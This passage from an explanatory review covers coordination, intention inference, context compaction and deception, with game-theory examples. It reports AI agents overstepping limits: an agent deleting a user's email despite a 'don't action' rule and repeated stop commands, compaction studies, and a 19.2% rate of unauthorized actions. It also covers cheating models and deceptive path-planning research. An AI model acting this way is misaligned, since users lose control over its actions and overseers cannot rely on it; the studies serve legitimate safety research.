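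Kodama and colleagues suggest that the friends relied on sound instead of sight. Speakers move their heads as they talk and listeners nod in response to the voice, so their heads can stay coordinated through a partition. Hand gestures are less useful to a partner who can't see them, and earlier research found that people make fewer of them when they're hidden. Kodama's team didn't count nods or gestures, so this explanation remains a guess. They also didn't test whether the extra head coordination helped the friends understand each other.

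Duet pianists provide a clearer case of compensation. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) describes an experiment by Goebl and Palmer that restricted how well the two players could hear each other. The pianists raised their fingers higher, which gave their partners something to watch, and they kept precise time. The paper also describes an experiment in which pairs tried to reach targets at the same moment. They exaggerated their movements more when they could see each other than when they couldn't, and this improved their timing.

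People seem to put effort into signals that can get through. To do so they have to know what their partner is missing, which is easy with a partition and harder with a robot whose camera has lost sight of them. (A robot can follow the same principle by allowing for what a person can't see when it chooses its own movements.)

It is hard to compensate for a hidden cue when few others are available. In *Effects of a Fragmented View of One's Partner on Interpersonal Coordination* (Brown and Meulenbroek, 2016), seven pairs of dance students stood back to back and performed a sequence of arm positions in silence after hearing eight metronome beats. In some trials, one dancer could see part of the other in a mirror. This made the pair's hand movements more closely correlated and steadier, but it didn't significantly lengthen the time they stayed in sync. Once a pair had drifted apart, they never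 got back in sync during that trial. The dancers all knew the sequence, so the hidden cue concerned their partner's timing, not their partner's goal.

### Agents that can't see everything

Testing whether an AI agent can cope with hidden cues requires care in choosing what to hide. In the original Overcooked, both cooks see the whole kitchen, yet agents that learn the game by playing with copies of themselves often do badly with strangers. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that much of this apparent failure of zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner one has never trained with, came from landing in unfamiliar situations. They trained ten agents from starting positions that had come up when different agents played together, although each agent still practised only with itself. The average score with strangers rose from 59 to 140 in one kitchen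 and from 138 to 193 in another.

OvercookedV2 shortens each cook's view, varies the recipe, and displays the recipe where only a nearby cook can see it. In some kitchens only one cook can get near enough, so the other has to learn the recipe from that cook's behaviour, for example from the ingredient that goes into the pot. A shorter view alone would not have tested whether agents can read their partners, because an agent can often work out the hidden part from what it does see, and if nothing in the game is random, it can succeed with a memorized routine.

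In a simple kitchen of this kind, agents trained in the usual way scored 172 with a copy of themselves and 36 with strangers. Training from varied positions raised the score with strangers to 112, so unfamiliar situations still accounted for much of the gap. This training helped less in a kitchen where the cooks had to work out a code as they played, using only feedback on whether each delivery was correct. The score with strangers rose from −81 to −55, while the same agents scored 145 and 161 with copies of themselves. In training, agents had developed private codes, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, that strangers couldn't interpret. All the partners were programs, so the scores don't show how well agents would coordinate with people.

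*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a partner who goes out of sight. In its main test, a cooking game about making burritos, each agent sees only a seven-by-seven square of cells around itself. When the partner leaves that square, part of the program keeps estimating where the partner is and which basic actions it is likely to take. It doesn't identify the partner's subtask, such as "washing plates".

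The program learns to estimate a hidden partner's position and actions during training, where it can check its estimates against the real ones. It also learns to spread its location estimate over the places the partner could have reached since going out of sight. After 50 steps without a sighting, the partner could be anywhere. The part of the program that chooses actions receives these estimates and a measure of how uncertain the location is. A separate technique gives the program more varied simulated partners to practise with.

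The agent scored an average of 249.0 with twelve unfamiliar partners in an open kitchen, compared with 165.5 for the best alternative. In a ring-shaped kitchen, where partners often disappear behind the centre block, it scored 125.8 against 77.3. In a kitchen that kept the two agents apart, the scores were 25.4 and 24.0, too close to show which was better. When Yang and colleagues blocked the agent's estimates from reaching the part that chooses actions, its score fell most with the partners who spent the most time out of view.

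The new agent also did better than the other two when playing with people. Each of 66 participants played for two minutes with each of the three agents, without knowing which was which. They scored an average of 476.0 with the new agent, compared with 370.4 and 355.7 with the other two. Of the 66 participants, 48 ranked the new agent first.

Yang and colleagues also blacked out the agent's entire view at random on a fifth of all steps, and its score in the open kitchen fell from 249.0 to 207.1. The agent has more information when a partner walks out of view than during a blackout, because the place where the partner disappeared limits where it can be. The estimates had the most influence on the agent's choices soon after the partner disappeared, and less after a long absence.

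Prediction did not help every agent. When the researchers trained an existing agent, GAMMA, to also predict its partner's action and future location, its score fell from 163.3 to 88.7. GAMMA used the same internal representation for predicting and choosing actions, whereas the new agent keeps a separate memory for predictions. That may explain the difference, although the two agents also predicted slightly different things.

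### Observing, sharing and predicting

An agent might work better with a partner it can't see because it sees more, knows more about its surroundings or predicts better. Most experiments mix these explanations together, but *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) separated them. Two agents run by the same language model, one playing a robot and the other a human, did 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen, in simulated homes. Both knew the layout but had to find the objects, and they couldn't send each other messages. Only the "human" could clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off.

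The researchers could turn three things on or off:

- **Observing.** While the agents were in the same room, each got a short description of what the other was visibly doing, such as "Walking in hallway_1". It also got whatever the other could see at that moment. Otherwise it learned only that its partner was in another room.
- **Sharing.** When the agents met in a room, they pooled what they knew about where objects were and what state they were in. Nothing in the pooled record showed which agent had moved or found an object.
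- **Predicting.** Before choosing its own action, each agent had to name its partner's next one.

Four models went through all eight combinations. The table gives the percentage of tasks they completed, first without prediction and then with it.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither observing nor sharing | 60.9 → 55.0 | 76.0 → 72.9 | 80.4 → 76.0 | 82.3 → 75.2 |
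| Sharing only | 54.3 → 56.2 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 82.2 → 75.6 |
| Observing only | 58.8 → 56.6 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Both | 62.3 → 57.2 | 77.5 → 72.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

Observing and sharing did little to improve the success of the three stronger models, but they made the agents more efficient. Observing reduced unnecessary object moves for every model and cut DeepSeek's share of wasted effort from 38.2% to 28.1%. Sharing shortened the tasks by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek because the agents spent less time searching. The "human" usually kept working after the robot had finished, and having both kinds of information shortened that period.

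The smallest model did worse with sharing alone. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that its records showed objects in new places and it couldn't tell that its partner had moved them. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits another result: the same model did best when it could also see what its partner was doing.

Asking for predictions lowered success in 15 of the 16 pairs of model and context, by between 2.1 and 7.1 points. In the other pair, success rose by 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences mean little individually, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

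Szlatincsán and colleagues think the agents committed too early. An agent that expects its partner to fetch the last plate may treat the plate as dealt with and move on, and if the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches it. In 11 of the 16 pairs, wasted effort fell when the agents made predictions, which suggests that they were leaving jobs to each other more often than duplicating them. DeepSeek's results also fit this explanation, since the loss from predicting shrank from 7.1 points to 2.4 as its robot's predictions improved from 27.9% to 49.0% correct. Gemini's results fit this pattern only loosely, and the Llama models' results didn't fit it at all.

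The best model correctly predicted the type of its partner's next action, such as walking or picking something up, only about 35% of the time. The figures for DeepSeek are higher because they also count as correct any prediction that named what the partner was already doing.

There may also be more mundane causes. Asking for a prediction made the prompt longer and added a description of everything the partner could do. Each response was also limited to 250 tokens (word fragments), so making a prediction may have left the model less room to reason about its own task. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of predicting.

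Even when the two Llama models had complete knowledge of the house and its objects at all times, prediction lowered success in all four comparisons. Hidden partners therefore don't fully explain the loss either. The larger model lost only 1.6 points in one comparison and 0.6 in the other, so better information may have removed most of the harm. All four models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might predict well enough to benefit.

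Prediction helped Yang and colleagues' agent but hurt the language models. One likely reason is that the first agent's estimates include their uncertainty, and the agent learned in training how far to rely on them. The language models had to name a single action, which then stayed in the text they worked from. For example, a hunter who is 52% sure that his partner is after the stag would name "stag" if he had to pick one. If he then acted as though he were certain, he would join a hunt that loses 0.06 on average. If he used the probability itself, he would stay with the hares. Szlatincsán and colleagues recommend that a household robot treat its prediction of what a person will do as a hypothesis and confirm it by observation before acting on it.

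## What happens when there is too much to interpret?

An observer with a perfect view can still fail to read an intention. Suppose a helper stands beside a cook who knows 30 recipes, all equally likely tonight, and every one of them starts with a pan of water on the stove. The cook fills a pan. The helper multiplies each recipe's prior, 1/30, by the probability *L* that someone making it would fill a pan first, and divides by the total:

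(1/30 × *L*) ÷ (30 × 1/30 × *L*) = 1/30.

Because *L* is the same for every recipe, it cancels out. The probability of each recipe stays at 1 in 30, no matter how clearly the helper saw the pan.

The helper learns only from steps that some recipes include and others don't. If the cook then chops an onion, and only ten of the recipes call for one, the probability of each of those ten rises to 1 in 10. Even if every later step halved the list, the helper would need about three more steps to reach a single recipe. With two recipes left, each has a probability of 50%, still below the 54.5% that the hunter needed before going after the stag. By then, the cook may have done most of the work alone.

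The list also grows quickly if the cook is making more than one dish. There are 435 ways to choose two recipes out of 30, and 4,060 ways to choose three. A program that uses inverse planning has to work out at least one plan for every candidate, so a long list makes it slower as well as less certain.

Some help, such as lighting the stove or washing the knife, is useful whichever recipe the cook has chosen. But fetching cream when the cook needs coconut milk wastes a trip, and pouring the cream in ruins dinner.

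### An unclear request in a shared grid

A few words can narrow down what a person wants faster than several actions can, but people leave a lot out when they ask for things. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) introduces the Instruction Inference Task to test how well an agent fills those gaps. The task takes place on a grid with walls, locked doors, coloured keys and gems. A simulated person walks part of the way to a gem and then asks for help. The agent has to work out which gem the person wants and what they need to reach it.

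In one scenario, the person stops beside a red door and asks for the red key. The gem they seem to want is behind both that door and a yellow one. An agent that took the request literally would bring only the red key and leave the person stuck at the yellow door, so the right response is to bring both keys.

Eight of the 20 instructions are clear, six leave out something the agent needs, and six have more than one plausible meaning. Saad and colleagues tested three language models with two prompts. One prompt contained two worked examples and closely matched the description that 52 human participants received. The other contained seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and extra rules requiring the model to infer which gem the person wanted. All figures in the table are percentages.

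| | Identified the goal, two examples | Identified the goal, seven examples | Correct plan, two examples | Correct plan, seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 85 | 25 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 80 | 55 | 70 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| People | 80.4 | – | 71.2 | – |

GPT-4o's 85% is 17 of 20 scenarios, so its lead over people could easily be chance, and it had more guidance than they did. In the fairer comparison, with two examples, people did better than all three models, although the gap with DeepSeek-R1 narrowly missed statistical significance. The scores combine clear and unclear instructions, so they don't show how well anyone did on the unclear ones alone. All three models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

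The models' errors in judging whether instructions were clear may matter more than the scores. With two examples, GPT-4o classified all 20 instructions as unclear. With seven, it still misclassified five of the eight clear ones. An agent like this couldn't use its own judgments of clarity to decide when to ask a clarifying question.

Participants had the most trouble with a scenario in which a person asks an agent for "the red key" while walking toward a blue one. There are two red keys, one within the agent's reach and one behind a blue door. The person plans to collect the blue key while the agent fetches the red key it can reach. Some participants chose the red key behind the blue door or considered only gems behind a single red door, and 56% identified the goal.

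### What the cook thinks the helper thinks

The helper has still more to consider if the cook is watching too. Suppose the helper reaches for a bowl and the cook calls out, "Not that one." To understand this, the helper has to work out what the cook thinks the helper is about to do with the bowl. This is second-order theory of mind, a belief about someone else's belief, whereas working out what the cook wants is first-order.

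Each further level multiplies the possibilities. Suppose the helper considers 30 recipes the cook might be making. For each one, the cook might think the helper has any of the 30 in mind, which makes 900 combinations. A third level raises the number to 27,000 and a fourth to 810,000. If a program checked one combination per millisecond, the first level would take 0.03 seconds and all four together would take about 14 minutes. Even this count is simplified, because it treats each belief as a single guess, when people usually give some weight to several.

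In the Stag Hunt, reasoning about a partner's beliefs has no obvious stopping point. The partner faces the same choice as the hunter, so the hunter needs to know how sure the partner is that the hunter will cooperate. That depends on how sure the partner thinks the hunter is, and so on.

Partners who want to cooperate often need only a few levels of nested reasoning. Saad and colleagues argue that first-order reasoning is often enough to make sense of an unclear instruction, while deeper levels are more common in negotiation and deception. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that learned approximations could reduce the computation that nested reasoning requires. In the kitchen, the helper could consider only the two or three recipes that the cook is most likely to have in mind, though the actual recipe might not be among them.

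### When a request arrives in pieces

After working for someone for hours, an agent may have too much to read, even if the person has explained everything. A traveller might ask an assistant to book a train, then say that she can't leave before noon, and later mention that she is bringing a bicycle. The assistant has to combine all three remarks, even though the last one doesn't look like part of a booking.

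In a 2025 test, Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into separate facts and revealed one per turn, a design that *SeDT* (2026) describes. Language models did substantially worse this way than when they received the whole instruction for the same task at once.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that Laban's team blamed unreliable models for the losses, but argue that the cause is a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them. When they added a program that used past interactions to rewrite a user's remarks as explicit instructions, the losses shrank significantly.

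Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, instead trained models to respond to a request given in pieces as they would to the complete request. The trained models reached between 92% and 100% of their single-turn performance. Chen and colleagues report that even frontier models have the problem, but they tested their training method on fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

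Both results suggest that the models could do the tasks but had trouble putting the request together. They don't settle the disagreement, because a clearer request would help both a model that misreads people and one that is merely unreliable with scattered information.

*Slipstream* (2026) describes another problem, "context rot", in which a model becomes less accurate as its text gets longer, even though everything relevant is still there. It cites a study by Du and colleagues that found accuracy losses of between 13.9% and 85%.

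### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting messages anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts about the incident on his blog, with a screenshot of the agent running commands to throw away everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, Yue told it to stop three times from her phone, but it carried on. She then ran to the computer hosting it, "like I was defusing a bomb". Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had deleted her entire inbox, though the commands in the screenshot were narrower.

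Yue blamed *compaction*. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long job approaches that limit, the software typically asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. Yue had used the same instruction on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

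This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the messages in which Yue told the agent to stop. Those messages came after the deletions had begun, so a summary written earlier couldn't have omitted them. Either they didn't reach the model while it was working, or the model read them and kept going.

### What summaries leave out

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on the incident. The researchers asked an agent run by an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to suggest deletions from an inbox but delete nothing until told to. Once the text exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The researchers then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorize any deletions.

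Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted email in two of those (8%). It deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing (37%). Losing the rule therefore seems to account for most of the deletions.

When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions, so forgetting the rule can't explain those deletions. The agent may have misunderstood the task because of the summary. Wang and colleagues describe one session in which the summary had changed a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional email and spam.

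Wang and colleagues then tested several ways of compacting text on a wider set of standing rules. On average, only 17% of the rules remained afterwards. Retention was much lower when there was more text. In one set of agent records, it reached about 90% with 10,000 tokens, but with 100,000 the best setup using an open model kept only 36.3%. Calling the rule important helped somewhat, as did repeating it, up to a point.

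Recording the rules separately from the summary worked much better. A small model read each of the user's messages, copied any standing rule into a list, and attached the list to the summary. The list contained more than 90% of the rules. The researchers also gave a model questions with two possible answers, one of which obeyed the rule. With only the summary, the model chose that answer about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. With the list, it did so 93–96% of the time.

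Stronger models also lose rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, asked models to rebuild existing programs under three rules: they couldn't copy the original, use the internet, or submit something that merely wrapped or adapted it. The average summary by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The losses accumulated because each summary drew on the one before. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and nearly two after the tenth. Some models cheated, but they started before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain the cheating.

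Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had stated 269 requirements before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, a far larger share than in Wang and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that many of these requirements described the product. Summaries lost only 6.2% of feature requests, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

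These summaries mostly preserved the user's goal but often left out how the user wanted the agent to reach it. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. If it forgets which feature it was building, it can check the unfinished code, but it can't learn from the code that the user wanted a certain file left alone.

### Limits that nobody stated

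Yue had at least stated her rule, whereas the agents studied in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) mostly had to infer what they weren't allowed to do. The paper opens with the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the suggestions but also deletes some unimportant promotional messages, which she hadn't asked it to do.

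The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority and developed them into 286 tasks. Each task specified at least one action that the user hadn't authorized, but the agent could finish the job without it. Four models, each with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of supporting software, attempted every task, making 6,864 runs in total. The agents overstepped in 1,315 runs (19.2%). The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3.

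Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user can expect an agent to overstep in one of every five delegated tasks. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the study's tasks came from known failures and put pressure on the agent to repeat them. But no run was set to last more than about five minutes, so the study leaves out the long jobs in which compaction causes trouble.

An agent may overstep because it misreads what the user wants or because it ignores a limit it knows about, and the tasks allow for both. Some instructions are vague about where to stop, or have two plausible meanings when the user intends only one. In other tasks, the approved method takes more steps than an unapproved shortcut, or there is so much material that the agent may lose track of an early detail that sets the limit. The study doesn't report a separate rate for each kind of pressure, so readers can't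 tell how much of the 19.2% comes from misreadings and how much from knowing violations.

The study's design makes misreading the more likely explanation, though. The researchers checked that nothing the agent could read revealed where the limit was. A simulated user would refuse an unauthorized action, but only if the agent asked. The agent asked the user a question before first overstepping in only 99 of the 1,315 runs with a violation, so it could have ignored a refusal in at most 7.5% of them. It might still have known of a limit in some other way, for example from one of the user's settings.

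Agents overstepped at almost the same rate overall with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). More effort lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 17.0% to 13.9% but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 16.2% to 19.6%. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). One possible reason is that a planted command looks more suspicious than a tempting item next to the one the user mentioned.

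Evaluators can disagree about whether an agent has crossed an unstated limit. In one task, a user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the request, but the AI judge that scored the runs considered it harmless context. The two agreed on 97 of 100 runs. Where they disagree, an agent can't settle the question by rereading the instruction, because the user may not have decided where the limit is.

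## Can an AI agent see through a disguised intention?

The cook and the traveller in the last section wanted their helpers to understand them. Someone who wants to mislead an observer can exploit inverse planning by predicting what the observer would infer from each step and choosing steps that fit a different goal.

### Hiding a goal and showing a false one

The military strategists Bell and Whaley divided deception into dissimulation, which hides the truth, and simulation, which shows something false. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies this division to machines.

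Suppose the second hunter is after hares and doesn't want the first to know. He can hide his goal by staying in camp until the last moment, which leaves the posterior for stag at 0.5. Or he can show a false goal by walking north for a minute before he doubles back, which raises the posterior to 0.88.

Showing a false goal does more harm here. An observer with a posterior of 0.5 knows he is in doubt, so he hunts hares and gets 0, while one at 0.88 goes to the stag ground, waits alone and loses 1.2. Watching a little longer doesn't protect him if the feint continues, because a second minute north would raise his posterior to 0.98.

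For moving agents, *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) reports that researchers have converged on two practical strategies, ambiguity and exaggeration. An ambiguous route keeps several destinations about equally likely, while an exaggerated one bends toward a decoy. The purpose isn't always hostile. In *Deceptive Robot Motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) suggest that deception can make games against a robot more engaging, and some actors want their allies, but not their rivals, to understand their movements.

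### The last deceptive point

Masters and Sardina, who showed how to rank destinations from a person's current position, also defined deception on a route. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a step is deceptive if the observer then considers some other goal at least as likely as the true one. A planner can therefore run the observer's calculation for each possible step and look for a route that stays deceptive without becoming too long.

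Every route has a last deceptive point, after which the true goal always looks more likely to an observer than any other goal. On some routes this is the starting point. There is also a radius around the true goal within which that goal looks the most likely wherever the actor stands. A detour inside that radius takes extra time without disguising the goal, so the actor should head straight for it.

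The radius follows from the extra-cost calculation. With one decoy, and an observer who starts with equal priors, it is

radius = (distance between the two goals + distance from start to true goal − distance from start to decoy) ÷ 2.

On the hunters' track, the two grounds are 20 minutes apart and each is ten minutes from camp. The radius is (20 + 10 − 10) ÷ 2, or ten minutes, the full distance from the camp to the hare ground. A hare hunter therefore reveals his target as soon as he steps south of the camp, and walking north first only delays this.

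If the grounds lay in open country, each still ten minutes from camp but only four minutes from each other, the radius would shrink to two minutes. He could walk to the midpoint between them, which keeps both equally likely to an observer all the way, and then turn toward the one he wants. The trip would take 11.8 minutes instead of ten, so deception adds little time when a plausible decoy is close to the true goal.

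Liu and colleagues built two kinds of deceptive agent. One picks steps that keep an observer as uncertain as possible while still making progress, and it stops pretending to head for a destination once the observer would no longer believe it. The other mixes steps toward its goal with steps that make little sense for any destination.

Each route's score was the observer's probability for the most likely decoy minus its probability for the true goal, averaged over the route. Honest agents scored −0.24 and ambiguous ones −0.16. The most irrational version scored −0.009, so on average the observer gave the true goal and the most likely decoy about the same probability. It sometimes took more than four times as long as the direct route.

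The observer in those tests was a program that did not allow for deception. The team then showed partial routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After seeing a quarter of a route, participants did little better than chance. Early in the honest agent's route, they also gave some false destination a higher probability, on average, than the true one, so even the honest agent scored as deceptive.

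Liu and colleagues suggest that the warning led people to look for tricks that weren't there. This is plausible, but scattered guesses could have produced the same result, because the score compares the true destination with whichever decoy a person thought most likely. Participants also earned only $4 for the session, which gave them little reason to think hard.

### An observer that learns

An observer may learn to see through a deception that is repeated. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, give the example of vans that carry cash through a city while thieves study their routes. In their simulation, an agent made 400 trips across a grid with five possible destinations. On each trip, an observer saw about the first half of the route and estimated the probability of each destination. The observer was then shown the full route and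 the true destination, and updated its model. The agent found out what probabilities the observer had assigned.

Agents with a fixed style of deception did well at first because the observer had trained only on honest routes. They lost this advantage as the observer learned their habits, and by the end it could recognize the true destination early in the trip. An agent that adjusted its behaviour after every trip also fell behind, because it was always responding to the observer's latest guess, and by then the observer had already learned from the same trip.

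Cao and colleagues' own program also adjusts after every trip, and every two trips it revises the starting point for these adjustments. Throughout the 400 trips, it kept the probability that the observer assigned to the true destination lower than any other method did, but its routes were slightly longer.

Learning still helped the observer against every method. In another test, simulated pirates chased the agent by heading for the destination the observer thought most likely. They caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but their success rate rose most slowly against the new program.

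The simulation gives the deceiver an unusual advantage, since few real adversaries would tell it their exact probabilities after each trip. It is also unclear why the new program works. Cao and colleagues argue mathematically that it anticipates how the observer will learn, but their argument relies on second-order derivatives, and the version they tested omits second-order terms to save computation. That version may have done better simply because its routes were more varied.

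The observer also has the advantage of learning the true destination every time. An agent that works with the same person every day can often learn this too, by seeing where the person ends up, but an agent dealing with a stranger has to rely on what it knows about how often people fake.

### How much faking can cooperation survive?

In the original Stag Hunt, a hare hunter has no reason to disguise his intention. He gets 0 whatever the other hunter does, and if he persuaded the other to go after the stag, he would do better to join in. So suppose that some hunters have bad knees and can hunt only hares, and that hares are scarce. If the other hunter wastes the day at the stag ground, the hare hunter catches more and gains an extra 0.5. Walking north for a minute and back lowers his payoff by 0.1.

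Let *q* be the share of hare hunters who imitate stag hunters perfectly during that first minute. The rest behave as before, and are 0.135 times as likely as a stag hunter to walk north. If the observer gives each goal a prior of one half,

posterior for stag = 1 ÷ (1 + *q* + 0.135(1 − *q*)).

| Hare hunters who fake | Posterior for stag after the minute north | Average payoff from joining the hunt |
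|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.10 |

Once *q* passes about 0.81, the posterior falls below the threshold of 0.545, and the observer should hunt hares whichever way his partner walks, just as he would if trees had blocked his view.

The fakers then gain nothing, but this also hurts honest partners. A hunter who walks north because he wants the stag looks exactly like a faker, so nobody joins him. He loses 1.2 if he goes anyway, and if he gives up he gets 0 instead of the 1 that both hunters could have had.

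If observers become wary and join only some of the people they see walking north, honest hunters may also give up before the fakers do. Faking always lowers the faker's payoff by 0.1 and raises it by 0.5 when it works, so it is worthwhile if it works more than 20% of the time. An honest stag hunter needs company more than 54.5% of the time to make the trip worthwhile. If observers join 40% of the time, fakers still benefit while honest hunters stay away. Fakers would drop out first only if the detour lowered their payoff by at least 0.27.

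An observer can make faking less worthwhile by deciding later. If he waits until his partner has walked north for five minutes, a faker has to waste ten minutes instead of two. At the same loss per minute, that cancels the whole gain of 0.5. But the observer also starts his own hunt later, and he would learn much less from waiting in open country where the two grounds are close together.

Excessive suspicion harms coordination even when few people fake. If only 10% of hare hunters fake but the observer believes that 90% do, he calculates a posterior of 0.52 and stays with the hares. The correct posterior is 0.82, so he gives up a hunt worth 0.60 on average.

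### Do competitors' movements give them away?

The calculation assumes that a faker can imitate a stag hunter perfectly, but the faker's body may reveal where he means to go. McMahon, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Subtle predictive movements reveal actions regardless of social context*, filmed pairs of people in a reaching game. The players sat on either side of a clear screen with two targets on it, and one player heard a signal through headphones indicating which target to touch. The partner tried to touch the same target at the same moment in the cooperative version, and to touch it first in the competitive version.

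New viewers watched short clips, without knowing whether each was cooperative or competitive, and guessed the target. Their guesses were better than chance at least 133 milliseconds before the player's finger left the table in cooperative clips, and about 100 milliseconds before in competitive clips. By the time the finger lifted, accuracy was as high as 80%.

A simple program that tracked motion in the videos performed about as well as the viewers, and found useful cues all over the player's body. It recognized the target earlier in cooperative games than in competitive ones, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for speed. Competitors moved almost twice as fast, at 221 centimetres per second compared with 114. A program trained on one version of the game could also predict reaches in the other, so the cues were partly the same.

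These players had a motive to conceal their aim, but the researchers had told them to go straight to the target and not to trick their partner, and they mostly just hurried. The study therefore shows how much people reveal when they compete without feinting, but not how well they could imitate a reach for the other target.

### Lies between allies

Deceiving someone with a false promise takes less skill than deceiving them with a movement. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They need allies to get ahead, but only one of them can win. Cicero, a program from Meta, drew wide attention in 2022 for playing at a high level while negotiating in ordinary English.

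In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. The human players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false.

People were bad at detecting lies. In 2,276 messages between humans, the senders admitted to 45 lies. Recipients suspected 162 messages and were right about five of them. If they had picked 162 messages at random, they would have caught about three lies.

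The human players were also more suspicious of Cicero, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet Cicero seems to have kept its word more often than people did. A program that compared players' promises with their moves found broken promises in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. These figures are rough because a check found that only about half of the broken promises the program flagged were real, and some players may have innocently changed their minds.

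People lied in about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other. They knew that computers were playing, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were computers.

Cicero's attempts to get a person to make a move they hadn't planned succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for attempts by other people. Distrust may explain part of the gap, but the study didn't test this. Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games. In separate games between copies of Cicero, the ability to communicate made little difference to the results, so Cicero probably won through tactics.

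### Offers that are too good to be true

The incentives behind a message might reveal a lie that its wording doesn't. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that uses Cicero's estimates of how good each position is for each player. For every proposal, the detector calculates three quantities called bait, switch and edge.

Suppose the second hunter says, "Go for the stag and I'll meet you there." The bait is how much the listener gains by agreeing if the promise is true. He gets 1 instead of 0, so the bait is 1. The switch is how much worse off he is if he agrees and the speaker goes elsewhere. He gets −1.2 instead of 1, so the switch is 2.2. The edge is how much the listener's agreement benefits a speaker who secretly hunts hares. It is 0.5 when hares are scarce and 0 in the original game, where the speaker has no motive to lie.

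These numbers measure only the temptation to deceive. An honest hunter with good knees could make the same offer, and a detector without information about his knees would calculate the same bait, switch and edge. The detector therefore also analyzes the wording of the message.

In a test on 1,000 messages from games between people, including 80 lies, the detector flagged about 20 messages, and all but one of those were lies. It caught only 24% of the lies. Most of those it missed contained no concrete proposal, so the detector had nothing to calculate. In a larger collection of games, people checked the flagged messages against the players' moves and found that 73% were lies.

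For comparison, the researchers asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the same 1,000 messages. It caught 55% of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages. Fewer than one in ten of the flagged messages were lies, and flagging at random would have been right 8% of the time. A player who rejected every message the model flagged would have rejected 412 honest ones, compared with one honest message if they had used the specialized detector. Current models are much stronger, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well they would do.

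### Finding the saboteurs

More recent evidence comes from Avalon, a party game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *AVCORP* because people already deceive AI agents outside games. They cite a 2025 case in which Claude carried out cyberattacks for attackers who had lied about who they were and what their work was for.

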